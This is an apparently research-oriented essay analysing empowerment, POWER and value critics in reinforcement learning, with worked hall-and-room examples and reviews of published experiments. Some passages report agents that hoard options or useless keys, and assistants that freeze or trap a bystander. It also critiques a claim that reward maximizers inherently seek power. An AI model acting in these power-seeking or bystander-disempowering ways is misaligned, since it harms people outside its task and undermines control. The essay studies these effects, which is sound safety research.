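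Let the potential be $\beta$ times empowerment, so it is $2\beta$ in the hall and 0 in a room. The agent now pays $2\beta$ when it enters a room, which looks like an even stronger reason to stay. But waiting costs something too. Each step in the hall earns $0.9 \times 2\beta - 2\beta$, or $-0.2\beta$, and over an endless wait these small losses also add up to $-2\beta$. The same is true of every other path, because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first cancel:

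$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The table gives the totals for $\beta = 0.6$.

| Reward | Wait forever | Enter at once |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 0 | 9 |
| Task plus a bonus for empowerment | 12 | 10.2 |
| Task plus shaping by empowerment | −1.2 | 7.8 |

With shaping, entering is better by 9, exactly as it is with the task alone, and this holds for any value of $\beta$.

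Shaping does change how the agent learns. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates include the potential. In effect, the designer gives the agent an initial guess that well-connected states are valuable, and the agent corrects it through experience.

The cancellation can fail if an episode stops early. If the agent is still in the hall when an episode ends after ten steps, it keeps a leftover reward of $0.9^{10} \times 1.2$, or about 0.42, for ending there. The original proof also assumes that the potential is a fixed score for each state, but a learned estimate of empowerment changes during training. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to a wider class of bonuses, including many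 learned ones. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), their method lets the agent collect bonuses during an episode and subtracts the accumulated amount at the last step. In two small test worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

Most intrinsic rewards don't have this safe form, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, although experiments show that many of them help agents explore. Shaping also has a drawback for a designer who wants an agent to keep its options open for tasks its reward doesn't cover. Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, a fully trained agent would give up those options as readily as one trained without shaping.

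SEE handles the problem by dividing the work between a seeking policy and a skill that takes over from it. The seeking policy has no task reward, so it would wait in the three-room hall. The skill isn't penalized for entering one room and losing access to the other two. *Scaling Empowered Agents* describes the seeking policy as accruing empowerment and the skill as spending it. However, the switch comes at a fixed time, and SEE then draws a skill at random. The experiments don't test whether an agent can tell when a task is worth giving up options for, or which skill to use.

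### Mixing empowerment with a task

In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) trained agents on a weighted sum of task reward (weight $\alpha$) and empowerment (weight $\beta$). They expected empowerment to help most early in training, when an agent is still bad at its task.

They tried two versions. One trains a separate policy for empowerment and gives the main agent a bonus in each state for the information that the separate policy's actions carry. That can make waiting pay, as in the three-room hall. The other version requires the agent's own actions to carry the information. At each step it adds

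$$\beta \log \frac{p(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how likely the agent was to take action $a$, and $p(a \mid s', s)$ is how confidently one could infer that action from the next state. An agent that always waits earns nothing from this term, because its next action is never in doubt.

In the three-room hall with $\beta = 0.6$ and a task weight of 1, we can calculate that the best policy under this second version waits with probability about 0.31 at each step and otherwise enters a room, so the agent is usually inside within a step or two. The bonus for potential empowerment would have kept it in the hall forever. Even with no task reward, an agent under the second version would leave with probability about 0.23 at each step, because it earns the bonus only if it sometimes uses the doors.

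Leibfried and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten training runs for each method. Both learned faster than the standard methods at the start of three pendulum tasks. The version that used its own actions also started better on a four-legged robot. The version with a separate bonus improved a strong standard method, soft actor-critic, on a hopping robot and a humanoid. But neither version beat soft actor-critic consistently. Leibfried and colleagues explain that reward and empowerment can conflict, because a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment. They suggest changing the balance between the two during training, which would let a designer use empowerment early and remove it before it causes hoarding.

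### Camping on a toy

An empowerment-seeking agent can also get stuck on something that is easy to control and has many settings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to a person hooked on a computer game. An agent with a notebook, for instance, might fill it with random symbols, because each symbol reliably records what the agent did.

The paper argues that agents with any information-based reward face some version of this problem, and that the solution probably has to come from the environment. For future experiments, it proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy that each action depletes. When the supply runs low, the agent's movements would become unreliable and its empowerment would fall, giving it a reason to leave the toy and recharge. But this wouldn't stop the agent from returning to the same toy after recharging.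 In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, which includes a world with food and energy, an agent maximizing five-step empowerment still explored only locally, unlike a maximum occupancy agent.

SEE handles the problem by manually excluding health, hunger and thirst from empowerment in Crafter. This approach works when someone can list in advance which variables to exclude.

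Other agents might also disturb a toy or compete for it, but agents can agree to keep one toy each or serve as toys for each other. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, two agents take turns sending each other messages. If each gives a predictable reply that depends on the message it receives, both have high empowerment, since each controls what it will hear next. With 32 symbols, each could get 5 bits per exchange, although the messages are meaningless and accomplish nothing.

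### Several agents at once

When several agents share a world, each agent's actions add noise to the others' channels. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by looking for a set of action distributions in which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution. They then had each agent act to increase its empowerment.

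The first experiment linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent turned one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its agent swung its pendulum upright and kept it there, and the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could reach the top together, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would.

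Shah and colleagues then had one agent maximize the *other* agent's empowerment. With this help, the other agent could reach the top using motors that had been too weak before. The same measure can thus lead to domination or assistance, depending on whose empowerment an agent maximizes.

Their second world contained a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbors were heading. When the agents did not seek empowerment, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When they did, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. This result depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast it with earlier work in which agents maximized the number of different views they could reach, and came together and moved in the same direction.

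People who share a space with someone else's assistant may be in the position of the weaker pendulum. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's effective empowerment in grids of 25 squares with movable boxes and a bystander. The assistant's reward ignored the bystander. Other assistants, included for comparison, inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts per row, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

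| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differ clearly only in the last two rows. In one layout, an empowerment-trained assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, an assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would have done nothing for the user. The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever the bystander came near the user. The empowerment-trained assistants did this less, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because their estimates already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

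They also tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new reward raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals.

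## What would a critic trained only on task reward learn about options?

Most agents are rewarded only for a task, not for having options. States with many options often help with tasks, so a critic that predicts task reward well might rate them highly anyway. Whether it does depends on how many tasks the agent trains on and whether the critic receives the task as an input.

### One task

Designers typically fit a critic by least squares. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how training moves the critic's predictions toward targets that come either from sampled returns or from the critic's own estimates of later states. Both kinds of target reflect what the current policy earns on the current task.

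So if only one of hall A's rooms gives reward and the actor has learned to enter it, a perfect critic ranks hall A first, however many doors hall B has. If the reward is 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent starts in a random hall, the critic values hall A at 9 and the other two halls at 0.

A critic trained on one task can agree with the option count by luck. Suppose a designer gives each room an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and trains an agent on that task until it always picks the best room. Each of the six rooms beyond halls A and B is equally likely to be the best, so the critic rates hall B above hall A two times in three. For halls with 4 and 1,024 rooms, it rates the larger one higher 99.6% of the time. So one critic that prefers states with many options is weak evidence that critics in general do.

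### Many tasks and a critic that doesn't know which one

Now let the task change from episode to episode. The policy receives the task as an input, but the critic receives only the state, so it has to give hall B one rating for all tasks. If $G$ is the return and $v$ is the rating, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G-v)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \left(\mathbb{E}[G]-v\right)^2$$

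The rating affects only the last term, which is 0 when $v$ equals the average return. The critic therefore learns

$$V(s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,V_g^{\pi_g}(s)$$

where $V_g^{\pi_g}(s)$ is the on-policy value of state $s$ on task $g$, and $P(g \mid s)$ is how often the agent has task $g$ when it is in that state. This is an average over goals, although nobody asked for one.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes the same kind of averaging in an agent that assigns computing jobs to two servers. The agent's critic receives only the lengths of the two queues, so it predicts the average return over all the jobs that might arrive next.

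In the halls, suppose that each room's reward is again uniform between 0 and 1, with a new draw for every episode, and that chance still picks the hall. The policy enters the best room with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random room otherwise. The halls themselves pay nothing, so we can divide the return by 9 to get the average reward per step after the agent leaves the hall. For a hall with $n$ rooms that the agent can choose freely, the critic's rating is then

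$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n}{n+1} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the critic's rating equals the hall's POWER, which is 0.67 for hall A and 0.80 for hall B. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratings are 0.58 and 0.65. With $\varepsilon = 1$, both are 0.50, the same as hall C's rating at any $\varepsilon$, because an agent that picks rooms at random gains nothing from having more of them. The critic therefore rates a hall higher for having more rooms only to the extent that the policy can use them.

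If the agent is equally error-prone in every hall, errors shrink the differences between ratings but don't change their order. The order can change if the agent errs more often in large halls. For example, if it never errs in hall A but picks a random room in hall B more than 44% of the time, the critic correctly rates hall A higher.

(Bootstrapping gives the same ratings here because no two halls share a room. If they did, the critic's single estimate for a shared room would mix arrivals from both halls, which would pull the halls' ratings together.)

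### POWER for imperfect agents

This average is closely related to the corrected POWER that Turner and colleagues define for imperfect agents, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal. They call it *suboptimal POWER* and write it $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$. If the tasks in training come from the same distribution as the goals, and the task has no bearing on which state the agent is in, the critic learns

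$$V(s) = \bar R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s)$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward for being in $s$. So the critic's ratings can differ from suboptimal POWER in one respect. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a perfect policy, hall B's lead over hall A is worth 1.2 in undivided return. If hall A itself paid an average of 1.5 on arrival and hall B paid nothing, the critic would rate hall A higher, although POWER would still favor hall B.

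Turner and colleagues also show how the score of a single state changes as an agent learns, even though the environment stays the same. In their example with two actions that are almost impossible to discover, five final states lie beyond the starting state. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, the starting state's score is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 once the agent can reach three of the final states at will, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. A critic without access to the task should show the same rise during training.

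### What the policy and the critic know

Hiding the task from the critic is one of several possible designs. The table gives a perfect critic's ratings under several of them, assuming uniform rewards and a policy that makes the best use of what it knows.

| Arrangement | Hall A | Hall B | Hall C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy knows the task, critic doesn't | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Policy and critic both know the task | Varies | Varies | Varies |
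| Neither ever knows the task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy picks hall A or B already knowing the task, critic doesn't know it | 0.86 | 0.86 | Not offered |
| Agent learns the task after it enters a hall, critic rates the hall before then | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the critic also receives the task, it has a separate target for each task, so it doesn't learn to average over them. It rates hall A above hall B on a third of tasks. Averaging its ratings of one state over all tasks still recovers POWER, which no single rating provides.

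Designers have a good reason to give the critic this information. A critic without the task makes a typical error of 0.16 in hall B and 0.24 in hall A, and no amount of training can remove it. A *baseline* is a number, usually the critic's prediction, that is subtracted from the return before the update. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) notes that a baseline that depends on both state and goal may make the policy's updates less noisy. When Mao and colleagues gave the critic the sequence of arriving jobs for the two servers, the variance of the updates fell by a factor of 50 and the agent's reward in tests rose by a third.

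When neither the policy nor the critic ever learns which task it faces, the agent has to use one policy for every task. The best such policy maximizes the average reward function, which gives all fourteen rooms the same reward. POWER averages the reward of the best room for each task, whereas this agent gets only the reward of the room that is best on average. The difference is the value of knowing the task, which is 0.30 in hall B, 0.17 in hall A and 0 in hall C.

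Suppose a lobby opens onto hall A, which has two rooms, and hall B, which has four, and the agent is given the task before it leaves the lobby. It goes to whichever hall has the best of the six rooms. The average reward in that room is 6/7 whichever hall it is in, so the critic rates both halls at 0.86. Hall B's extra rooms affect only how often the agent goes there, which is twice as often as it goes to hall A. In general, a critic that averages over tasks learns something like POWER only if the agent doesn't choose its states to suit the task, and competent agents normally do choose them that way.

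### When the critic's average misleads the actor

A critic without the task does no harm on average if it serves only as a baseline for full returns, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged, as Mao and colleagues and many before them note. But many methods also use the critic to judge where an action leads, rating a move from $s$ to $s'$ by the critic's prediction error, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.

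In the lobby, $r$ is 0 and $V(s)$ is the same whichever hall the agent picks, so only $V(s')$ can favor one hall over another. A critic that isn't given the task assigns each hall the same $V(s')$ on every task, so the actor learns to go to the same hall every time. If it settles on hall B, the critic is trained on hall B with every task and rates it at 0.80. The critic rates hall A at 0.67 from occasional random visits, so the actor stays with hall B. Because of this flaw in the training method, the agent goes where POWER is highest even when its task information shows that the best room is in hall A, and it earns less reward.

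*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) analyzes a similar problem in agents whose policy uses the whole history while the critic receives only the current state. The critic averages over possible histories, so its value is inaccurate for the agent's actual history. The paper shows that this generally biases training.

### Learning the task late

An agent that learns its task only after entering a hall is the clearest case for a critic that values options. No critic could take the task into account before it is known, so any critic would have to average over tasks. The agent also can't have picked the hall to suit the task.

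Turner's trade-off between average reward and average optimal value applies here, however likely the task is to arrive at each step. Only POWER matters if every state has the same average reward, but if the task never arrives, only the average reward matters.

Options are worth less when the task may take long to arrive. Suppose the agent can wait in a hall, where it gets no reward, and has the same chance of learning the task at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting in hall B is better than entering a random room at once only if that chance is above about 19%. In hall A, which has fewer rooms to choose from, it has to be above 33%. An ordinary critic trained on this agent's returns would learn these trade-offs, because the return reflects both the loss from waiting and the benefit of choosing.

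Some agents have to infer the task from clues. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes how an agent that is unsure of its reward balances earning reward, learning what the reward is, and preserving option value. If a clue points to the best room with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to a random room otherwise, the earlier formula gives the value of a hall before the clue arrives. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, hall B is worth 0.77 and hall A 0.65. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how often the agent mistakes its task, not how clumsily it acts. Once the clue arrives, a critic that receives it rates the hall by the room the clue points to, and counts the other rooms only to the extent that the clue might be wrong.

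### Why the result resembles POWER and not empowerment

In every case above, both the critic and POWER average returns. Training never takes a logarithm of the number of outcomes or tests whether outcomes are distinguishable.

A critic trained only on task reward has nothing to learn from control that doesn't affect returns, such as control of the switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives a similar case, in which empowerment counts every bit of a variable that makes no difference to the task.

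A critic can learn empowerment if its reward is built for that purpose, as in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. It can learn any other state score $f(s)$ the same way, because under a fixed policy, a reward of $f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}f(s')$ makes $f$ the true value of every state. If a critic's ratings match empowerment on some task, we should first check whether the task's reward happens to track empowerment.

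### What shared features could add

So far each state has had its own rating. A neural network instead computes all its ratings from shared features, which could make it sensitive to options in two further ways.

One way is by generalizing to new states, since shared features spread whatever pattern held in training. Suppose a critic without access to the task predicts value as a linear function of the number of doors. Halls A and B would teach it that each extra door adds 0.067. It would then rate an unfamiliar hall with eight doors at 1.07, when the true value is 0.89 and no hall can be worth more than 1. That estimate is too high, but the preference for more doors carries over. The same critic trained only on the task that pays in one of hall A's rooms would learn to prefer fewer doors. With the return again divided by 9, it would rate hall A at 1, hall B at 0, and a hall with a single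 door at 1.5.

Even a critic that receives the task can learn to rate halls by their share of the rooms, if it can only add a number for the state to a number for the task and can't represent how the two interact. Suppose hall A has two rooms, hall B has four, and each of six tasks pays 1 in a different room. The correct rating for a hall is 1 if it contains the paying room and 0 otherwise. But if halls and tasks are paired at random, the best fit this critic can reach is 1/3 for hall A and 2/3 for hall B on every task.

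A larger network could represent the interaction, so it would not need this compromise. Schaul and co-authors (2015) trained networks to learn regularities across many value functions, and Turner and colleagues cite this work as a sign that some states are valuable for many rewards. A network could use the same regularities to estimate value for different rewards. We would need experiments to measure how much real critics rely on them.

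### Does a perfect reward maximizer contain an empowerment term?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, arguing that an ideal reward-maximizing agent also maximizes empowerment. Their post of the same name concludes that such agents can't avoid seeking power as a byproduct.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights each by its prior plausibility and the evidence, and plans for the highest expected reward. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) proposes a related agent, Self-AIXI, which replaces long-range planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$. Self-AIXI acts on an on-policy critic, taking the action with the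 highest value on the assumption that it will follow $\zeta$ afterwards.

Hayashi and Takahashi have Self-AIXI choose the action that maximizes

$$Q(a) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's value and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. They describe the last term as already part of Self-AIXI and reinterpret it as empowerment. But Catt and colleagues' definition contains only $Q(a)$. There is also a problem with the sign. With a positive $\lambda$, as in the definition, the term penalizes actions that the optimal policy favors more than $\zeta$ does, although its stated purpose is to move $\zeta$ toward $\pi^*$. The appendix later treats $\lambda$ as negative.

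The definition of empowerment that they start from is close to the usual one. It is the highest mutual information, over all ways of choosing actions, between the agent's next $k$ actions and the history that results. (Taken literally this gives every state the same score, because their histories include the actions themselves.) They then use the variational bound, with $\zeta$ as the decoder, and arrive at

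$$\text{variational empowerment} = I - \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and the sum runs over the next $k$ steps. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the KL term shrinks to 0 and the left-hand side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that learning to maximize reward also maximizes empowerment.

The derivation goes wrong when it fixes the agent's behaviour at $\pi^*$ and from then on maximizes only over the decoder. Suppose an agent in hall B knows its task, so the optimal policy always takes the same door and $I$ is 0. If $\zeta$ at first gives all four doors equal probability, the KL term is 2 bits and variational empowerment is −2 bits. Learning raises it to 0. In hall A it rises from −1 bit to 0. The two halls end with the same score, although true empowerment is 2 bits in hall B and 1 bit in hall A. The bound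 has become tight, but the agent has gained no options and has no reason to look for any.

The mutual information in the formula also appears to run the wrong way. To measure influence on the world, a decoder has to infer actions from what happened afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi instead use the probabilities that the policy gives each action based on what came before it, so the formula measures the information that flows from observations into later actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues call this *plasticity* in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). They prove that the information shared by actions and observations is exactly the sum of this flow and the flow from actions to observations. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets out the definitions of plasticity and empowerment side by side. If a lamp flashes one of two colors at random and an agent presses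 the button of the same color, but the buttons do nothing, the agent has 1 bit of plasticity per flash and no empowerment.

The argument also depends on Self-AIXI coming to behave like AIXI. Catt and colleagues proved that its expected reward converges to AIXI's, but only under an assumption about its behaviour that they conjectured to be true in all but exotic cases. Even with equal reward, the policies could differ, since two actions can be equally good. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes further gaps in the proof, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a case in which Self-AIXI doesn't converge to AIXI. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) dropped the assumption and proved a weaker result, that an agent which occasionally explores at random ends up close to optimal. This fixes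 the convergence argument but not the step from convergence to empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi also argue informally that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, a pure reward maximizer might be indifferent between them, while an empowerment seeker would prefer the one with more control because it may lead to better strategies later. But AIXI also takes later reward into account, so it already prefers the region with more control if that region is likely to lead to more reward.

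AIXI can value options in this way without any empowerment term. If it believes that the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform, and that it will learn them when it enters a hall, it values hall B at 0.80 and hall A at 0.67. These are the halls' POWER scores when the distribution of goals is AIXI's own beliefs. If it were sure that all the rooms gave the same reward, it would value the halls equally, although hall B would still have twice the empowerment.

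## What do experiments show about critics trained on tasks?

In theory, a critic learns something like POWER if it averages over many tasks and the agent doesn't choose its states to suit the task. Only experiments can show whether real critics also come to value options outside those conditions. Several closely related experiments measure a network's features, the value of a random goal or an agent's behaviour, but none compares a critic's ratings with empowerment, option counts or POWER.

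### Features that reflect the layout of the world

A neural-network critic computes its rating in two stages. It turns the state into a list of numbers $\phi_1(s), \phi_2(s), \dots$, its *features*, and then adds them up with weights:

$$V(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s)$$

Training adjusts both the features and the weights. Features can contain information that the weights don't pass on to the rating, so a network could contain the information needed to count options even if its rating is unrelated to options.

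Critics are usually trained with *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which moves each state's estimate toward the estimates for the states that follow it. As a result, states that lead to one another tend to get similar estimates during training. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, showed that TD learning captures this structure even in a world with no reward.

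Suppose there are two rooms of two cells each. At every step the agent stays in its room with probability 0.9 and otherwise crosses to the other, and it is equally likely to land in either cell of the room it ends up in. Every reward is 0, so every cell's true value is 0. The critic starts with arbitrary estimates of 1 for one cell in the first room and 0 for the other three cells. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, fifty average updates of every cell bring the estimates to 0.21 for both cells in the first room and 0.09 for both cells in the second, so one could tell from the estimates which cells share a room.

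This happens because some differences between states fade faster than others. If one average step of the policy multiplies a pattern of differences by $\lambda$, each update multiplies it by

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - \gamma\lambda)$$

For the difference between two cells in the same room, $\lambda$ is 0 and the factor is 0.9. For the difference between the rooms, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the factor is 0.972, so that difference lasts much longer. A Monte Carlo critic, which learns from complete returns, shrinks every pattern at the same rate. Its estimate for the first cell would fall to 0.005 while the others stayed at 0, and the critic would learn nothing about the layout.

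But layout is different from options. All four cells in the example offer the same options, and the first room gets a higher estimate only because of where the critic happened to start. With more training, every estimate falls to 0.

Features can also learn the same structure. Lyle and Rowland studied a network that makes many value predictions from shared features using fixed weights. Its features come to span the patterns that fade most slowly. When reward is rare, however, the features can shrink toward zero. To counter this, Lyle and Rowland had the network also predict returns for randomly generated rewards. In tests on Atari games, this worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but learning was unstable in Seaquest.

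An agent with a single task has less reason to learn the layout. Tang and Munos (2023) point out in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* that a critic can predict one reward perfectly with a single feature that equals the value function. They found no guarantee that training on one reward captures the structure of the transitions, even in a world where every move is as likely as its reverse. They proved that in such a world, training moves the features toward capturing this structure if the network predicts enough random rewards and its weights adapt much faster than its features. In simulations of 100 random worlds with 30 states each, features captured more of the structure as the number of random rewards rose from one to eight. Across 15 Atari games, the extra predictions improved only marginally on a well-tuned standard agent.

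In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) trained features on random rewards alone. They made 100 reward functions, using randomly initialized networks to assign a reward of 1 to some game states and 0 to the rest. A large network then learned from recorded Atari play to predict how much reward an agent acting at random would collect under each function. The researchers froze its features and trained a new agent on the real game for 3.75 million steps, adjusting only the final weights. In many of the 46 games, it did about as well as DQN, a standard agent, does after 50 million steps.

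How much such features could reveal about options depends on whether the network predicts values for states or for actions. An agent that picks doors at random enters each of the eight rooms equally often, whether it starts in hall C or in a hall with eight doors it can choose freely. Every reward function therefore gives the two halls the same value under this random policy, so predictions of state values can't separate control from luck. But Farebrother and colleagues had their network predict a value for each action, and those values differ between actions only in the hall where the agent has a real choice.

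One could test whether a network's features contain an option count by training a small model, or *probe*, to predict the count from them. But if the maze is small enough for the features to identify every cell, the probe can memorize any number for each cell, including its option count. A better test would use mazes that were new to both the network and the probe, and compare the result with that of a probe trained on an untrained network's features. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the critic's weights use the information.

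### Preserving the value of one random goal

Krakovna and colleagues penalized an agent for making states harder to reach. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead penalized an agent for changing how well it could pursue a single random goal. They used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their number of living neighbors. In a typical task, the agent earns reward for creating gray cells in marked places. The reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers counted damage to them as a side effect.

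The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the resulting images into a single number. That number became the reward for the random goal. Another network spent a million steps learning $Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$, the value of each action for that goal. The agent then trained on its task with the reward

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|\,Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\text{do nothing})\,\big|$$

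so it paid for any action that changed its prospects for the random goal, whether for better or worse. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and only the task reward.

| Task | Side effects, relative to task reward alone | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create gray cells, many green patterns | 63% | Lower |
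| Create gray cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |

The random goal was based on what a network had learned about how these images vary. When the goal was instead a random weighted sum of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but only slightly in the others.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because a state's optimal value is heavily correlated across reward functions. The halls example suggests that one goal can stand in for many when an action destroys a great many options, but is a poor substitute when the difference is small. If two tasks each draw their room rewards independently, each favors hall B over hall A with probability 2/3, so they agree about the two halls with probability only 5/9. If the halls instead have 4 and 1,024 rooms, the tasks agree 99% of the time.

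Two of the SafeLife results count against a strong correlation. The task reward is a reward function too, and the agent trained on it alone did the most damage to the green patterns in most of these comparisons. If nearly all goals lost value together, that agent would have had some reason to be careful, although the gains from finishing its task may have outweighed the loss. The second result concerns the number of goals. If one goal works as a sample of many, a larger sample should work better. But in the first task, where Turner and colleagues varied the number, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. This surprised them, and they did not explain it.

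The experiments therefore support protecting options by adding a critic for a well-chosen extra goal. They give little reason to expect the task's own critic to protect options.

### Agents with more control often earn more reward

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) asked whether agents that do well at a task also have more empowerment. They recorded seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and five of those kinds in Minecraft, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and environment and over two billion steps. They shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of gray so they could count how often each action led from one image to another. From these counts they computed each agent's effective empowerment one step ahead.

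Across the 26 combinations, empowerment had a correlation of 0.41 with task reward. The variety of images that an agent saw correlated more strongly with reward, at 0.54. Empowerment's correlation with reward varied by game, from 0.61 in Seaquest to 0.00 in Montezuma's Revenge.

One of the seven agents never did anything, so it scored zero on both reward and empowerment, which raises the correlation between them in every game. If we leave it out and recalculate from the published values, the correlation is 0.53 in Seaquest but about −0.3 in both Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. With only six agents, these numbers are rough, but they aren't evidence of a dependable link between reward and empowerment.

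In Breakout, the agent with the most empowerment pressed buttons at random. Nearly every button moves the paddle, so random presses have many visible effects. Effective empowerment also can't exceed the variety in an agent's actions, so an expert that always makes the one right move in each situation scores 0.

Song and colleagues found stronger correlations among language-model agents, from 0.83 to 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and a shop's administration pages. The relationship was flat on the shop's public pages, perhaps because the tasks there depended on reasoning about prices. But the web tests compared only three language models, so even a correlation of 0.94 could easily arise by chance.

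A larger sample still wouldn't show how a critic rates different states, because these correlations only compare agents. Suppose that in every episode one of hall A's two rooms contains the reward, and the agent learns at the start which one. A skilled agent always enters the right room. It uses the two doors equally often, so it has 1 bit of effective empowerment in the hall, and it collects the full reward. A clumsy agent always takes the first door, so it has 0 bits and collects half the reward on average. Empowerment and reward therefore rise together across agents. Yet an accurate critic for either agent rates hall B at 0, despite its four doors, because no task gives a reward there.

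Song and colleagues also compared actions by the same kind of agent, which is closer to what a critic does. In a modified version of the shop's administration site, the agent had to find a hidden username and password and log in before starting its tasks. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated influence of 0.365 bits, compared with −0.127 bits for invalid ones. (A single action's score can be negative, although mutual information, which is an average, can't.) So the estimate rose at a moment when the agent's options multiplied. But every task required logging in, so a critic trained on those tasks would rate a successful login highly for that reason alone.

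### Collecting more keys than there are chests

An agent that values options in general might gather resources it has no use for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports something like this in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then moved the agents to mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

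The agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with shields, which protect an agent from monsters while it collects apples. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and another trained on episodes of 200 steps. Agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, and shields are then useless. In 200-step tests, the agent trained on shorter episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the other.

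A narrow rule is enough to explain why a critic would value surplus keys. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, an agent that holds $n$ keys can open $n$ chests, so if we ignore delay, each key adds the same amount of value. A critic that has learned that each extra key opens one more chest is right in that maze. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, the agent can open only $\min(n, 5)$ chests, so a sixth key adds nothing, but it still counts as a gain under this rule.

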